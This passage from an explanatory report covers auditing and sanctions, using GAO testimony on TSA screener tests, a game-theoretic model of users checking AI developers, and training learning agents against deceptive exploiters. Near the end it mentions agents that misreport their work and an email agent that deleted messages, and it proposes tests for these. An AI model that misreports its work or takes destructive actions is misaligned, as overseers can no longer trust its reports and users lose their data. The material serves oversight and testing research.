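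The clearest evidence of weak auditing comes from US airports. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016) is Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. It describes undercover tests of airport screeners that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been using local staff to run. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and at most of them screeners did worse than in the local tests. The TSA discovered the problem only because of this independent retest. It hadn't yet established the cause, but local testers may have made the tests easier, or screeners may have recognised them.

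Auditing the auditors adds very little work, even if every level of auditors is itself audited. If auditors examine 5% of outputs and a second team re-examines 5% of those, the second team looks at only one output in 400. Even an infinite series of such teams would raise the total workload from 5% to about 5.3% of outputs. The main problem is that higher levels see so few cases that they may take years to notice a decline. Planting violations would help, because it tests whether auditors are alert without waiting for a real violation.

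An audit also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Grover reported that the TSA didn't track whether it had carried out the recommendations from its undercover tests. GAO's later review, *Aviation Security*, concluded that the tests had improved but the TSA still needed to deal with the vulnerabilities they revealed.

### Sanctions and lapses in enforcement

Unlike the other measures, penalties aim to make users' vigilance unnecessary. In the model of Bashir and colleagues, developers keep building safe AI even if users never check, as long as the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety. This works only while the penalty is enforced, and the model also shows why a lapse could be dangerous.

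While the penalty works, checking brings users no benefit, so users who check become rare. If the penalty then falls well below the cost of safety, developers start to cut corners. With a monitoring cost of 0.5, users do best to adopt AI without checking until about half of developers are unsafe, to check when between about half and nine in ten are, and to refuse AI when more are. If developers change faster than users do, users may go from adopting without checking to refusing AI, with hardly any return to checking in between.

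Users can prevent this if enough of them are still checking. Without any penalty, safe development becomes worthwhile when about 14% of users check, if nobody refuses to adopt. Sanctions are therefore safer when combined with measures that keep a minority of users checking, such as free verification tools. The 14% figure depends on the model's payoffs, and nobody knows what it would be for a real AI company.

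Enforcement can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Grover reported that the TSA had switched TIP off for long periods on new X-ray machines because the software wasn't compatible. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results, and the agency had no process for identifying which ones. Where TIP was off, no screener could fall below the target that triggers retraining, so a lack of poor results was no evidence of good screening. A regulator could guard against this by publishing the number of inspections alongside the number of violations, because a fall in violations is reassuring only if the number and quality of inspections have held up.

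Employers can also penalise people who fail to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study of service workers who failed to check content written by AI, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. This suggests that even mild accountability could help, although the study doesn't appear to have tested this. Harsh penalties could instead encourage people to hide mistakes, as Segal warned after the Binance theft.

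### Training against exploiters

Learning agents need a different kind of protection, because further training can weaken a response that they aren't using. The natural remedy is to keep some exploitative partners in training. The two-weight network from the section on learning agents shows how much difference a few of them can make. It starts out cooperating after 95.3% of cooperative moves and 5% of defections. Suppose a policy-gradient method trains it to cooperate after cooperation and retaliate after defection, with the same reward for each correct response.

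| Share of rounds that follow a defection | How often the agent forgives a defection |
|---|---|
| None | Rises to 27% by the time it cooperates after 99.9% of cooperative moves, and keeps rising |
| 1% | Rises to about 18%, then falls |
| 10% | Rises to about 8%, then falls |

Peaceful rounds have the most influence early in training because there are so many of them. As the agent nears perfect cooperation, those rounds leave less to correct, and the few defections gain influence. Even 1% is enough to stop the decline eventually, but the agent is vulnerable until then. Developers could shorten this period by using more exploiters early in training. The numbers would differ in a large network, where the responses may overlap more or less than here.

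If the developer later removes the exploiters, forgiveness starts to rise again, but slowly if the agent already cooperates almost perfectly. At 99.9% cooperation, each peaceful round has only about one forty-fifth of the effect it has at 95.3%. Resistance could then last through much more training, though it would not be permanent. A table-based Q-learner, by contrast, would stay resistant until new defections changed its estimates.

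An agent that trains only against ALLD learns to retaliate against partners who defect from the start, but it could still learn that a partner who has behaved well for ten rounds is safe, and a TUD player would exploit that. Training should therefore include deceivers that wait for different lengths of time before defecting, for the same reason that planted faults have to resemble real ones.

Too many exploiters among the training partners could also make an agent hostile to partners who make honest mistakes. The developer should therefore include cooperators who occasionally defect by accident, and measure how often the agent restores cooperation with them. How forgiving the agent can safely be depends on the game's payoffs.

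Simulations provide little direct evidence that resistance lasts, because few include a long period without exploitation. Defections continued throughout the simulations of Li and colleagues and of Morozov and Feigel, so their results show only that agents can stay resistant while exploitation continues. A proper test would first train one group of agents against varied exploiters and another only with cooperators. It would then train both groups with cooperators for a long period before introducing deceivers that neither group had met. The researchers would have to measure retaliation several times during this second period, with learning switched off so that the measurements don't act as extra training.

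Developers can run much the same test on language models already in use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents tasks that nobody can complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether they admit failure. Similar tests could include other agents that misreport their work. It is important to repeat the tests when the developer retrains the model or someone changes its prompt, memory or tools. For example, a test on a full-sized inbox might have revealed the problem with Yue's email agent before it deleted anything.
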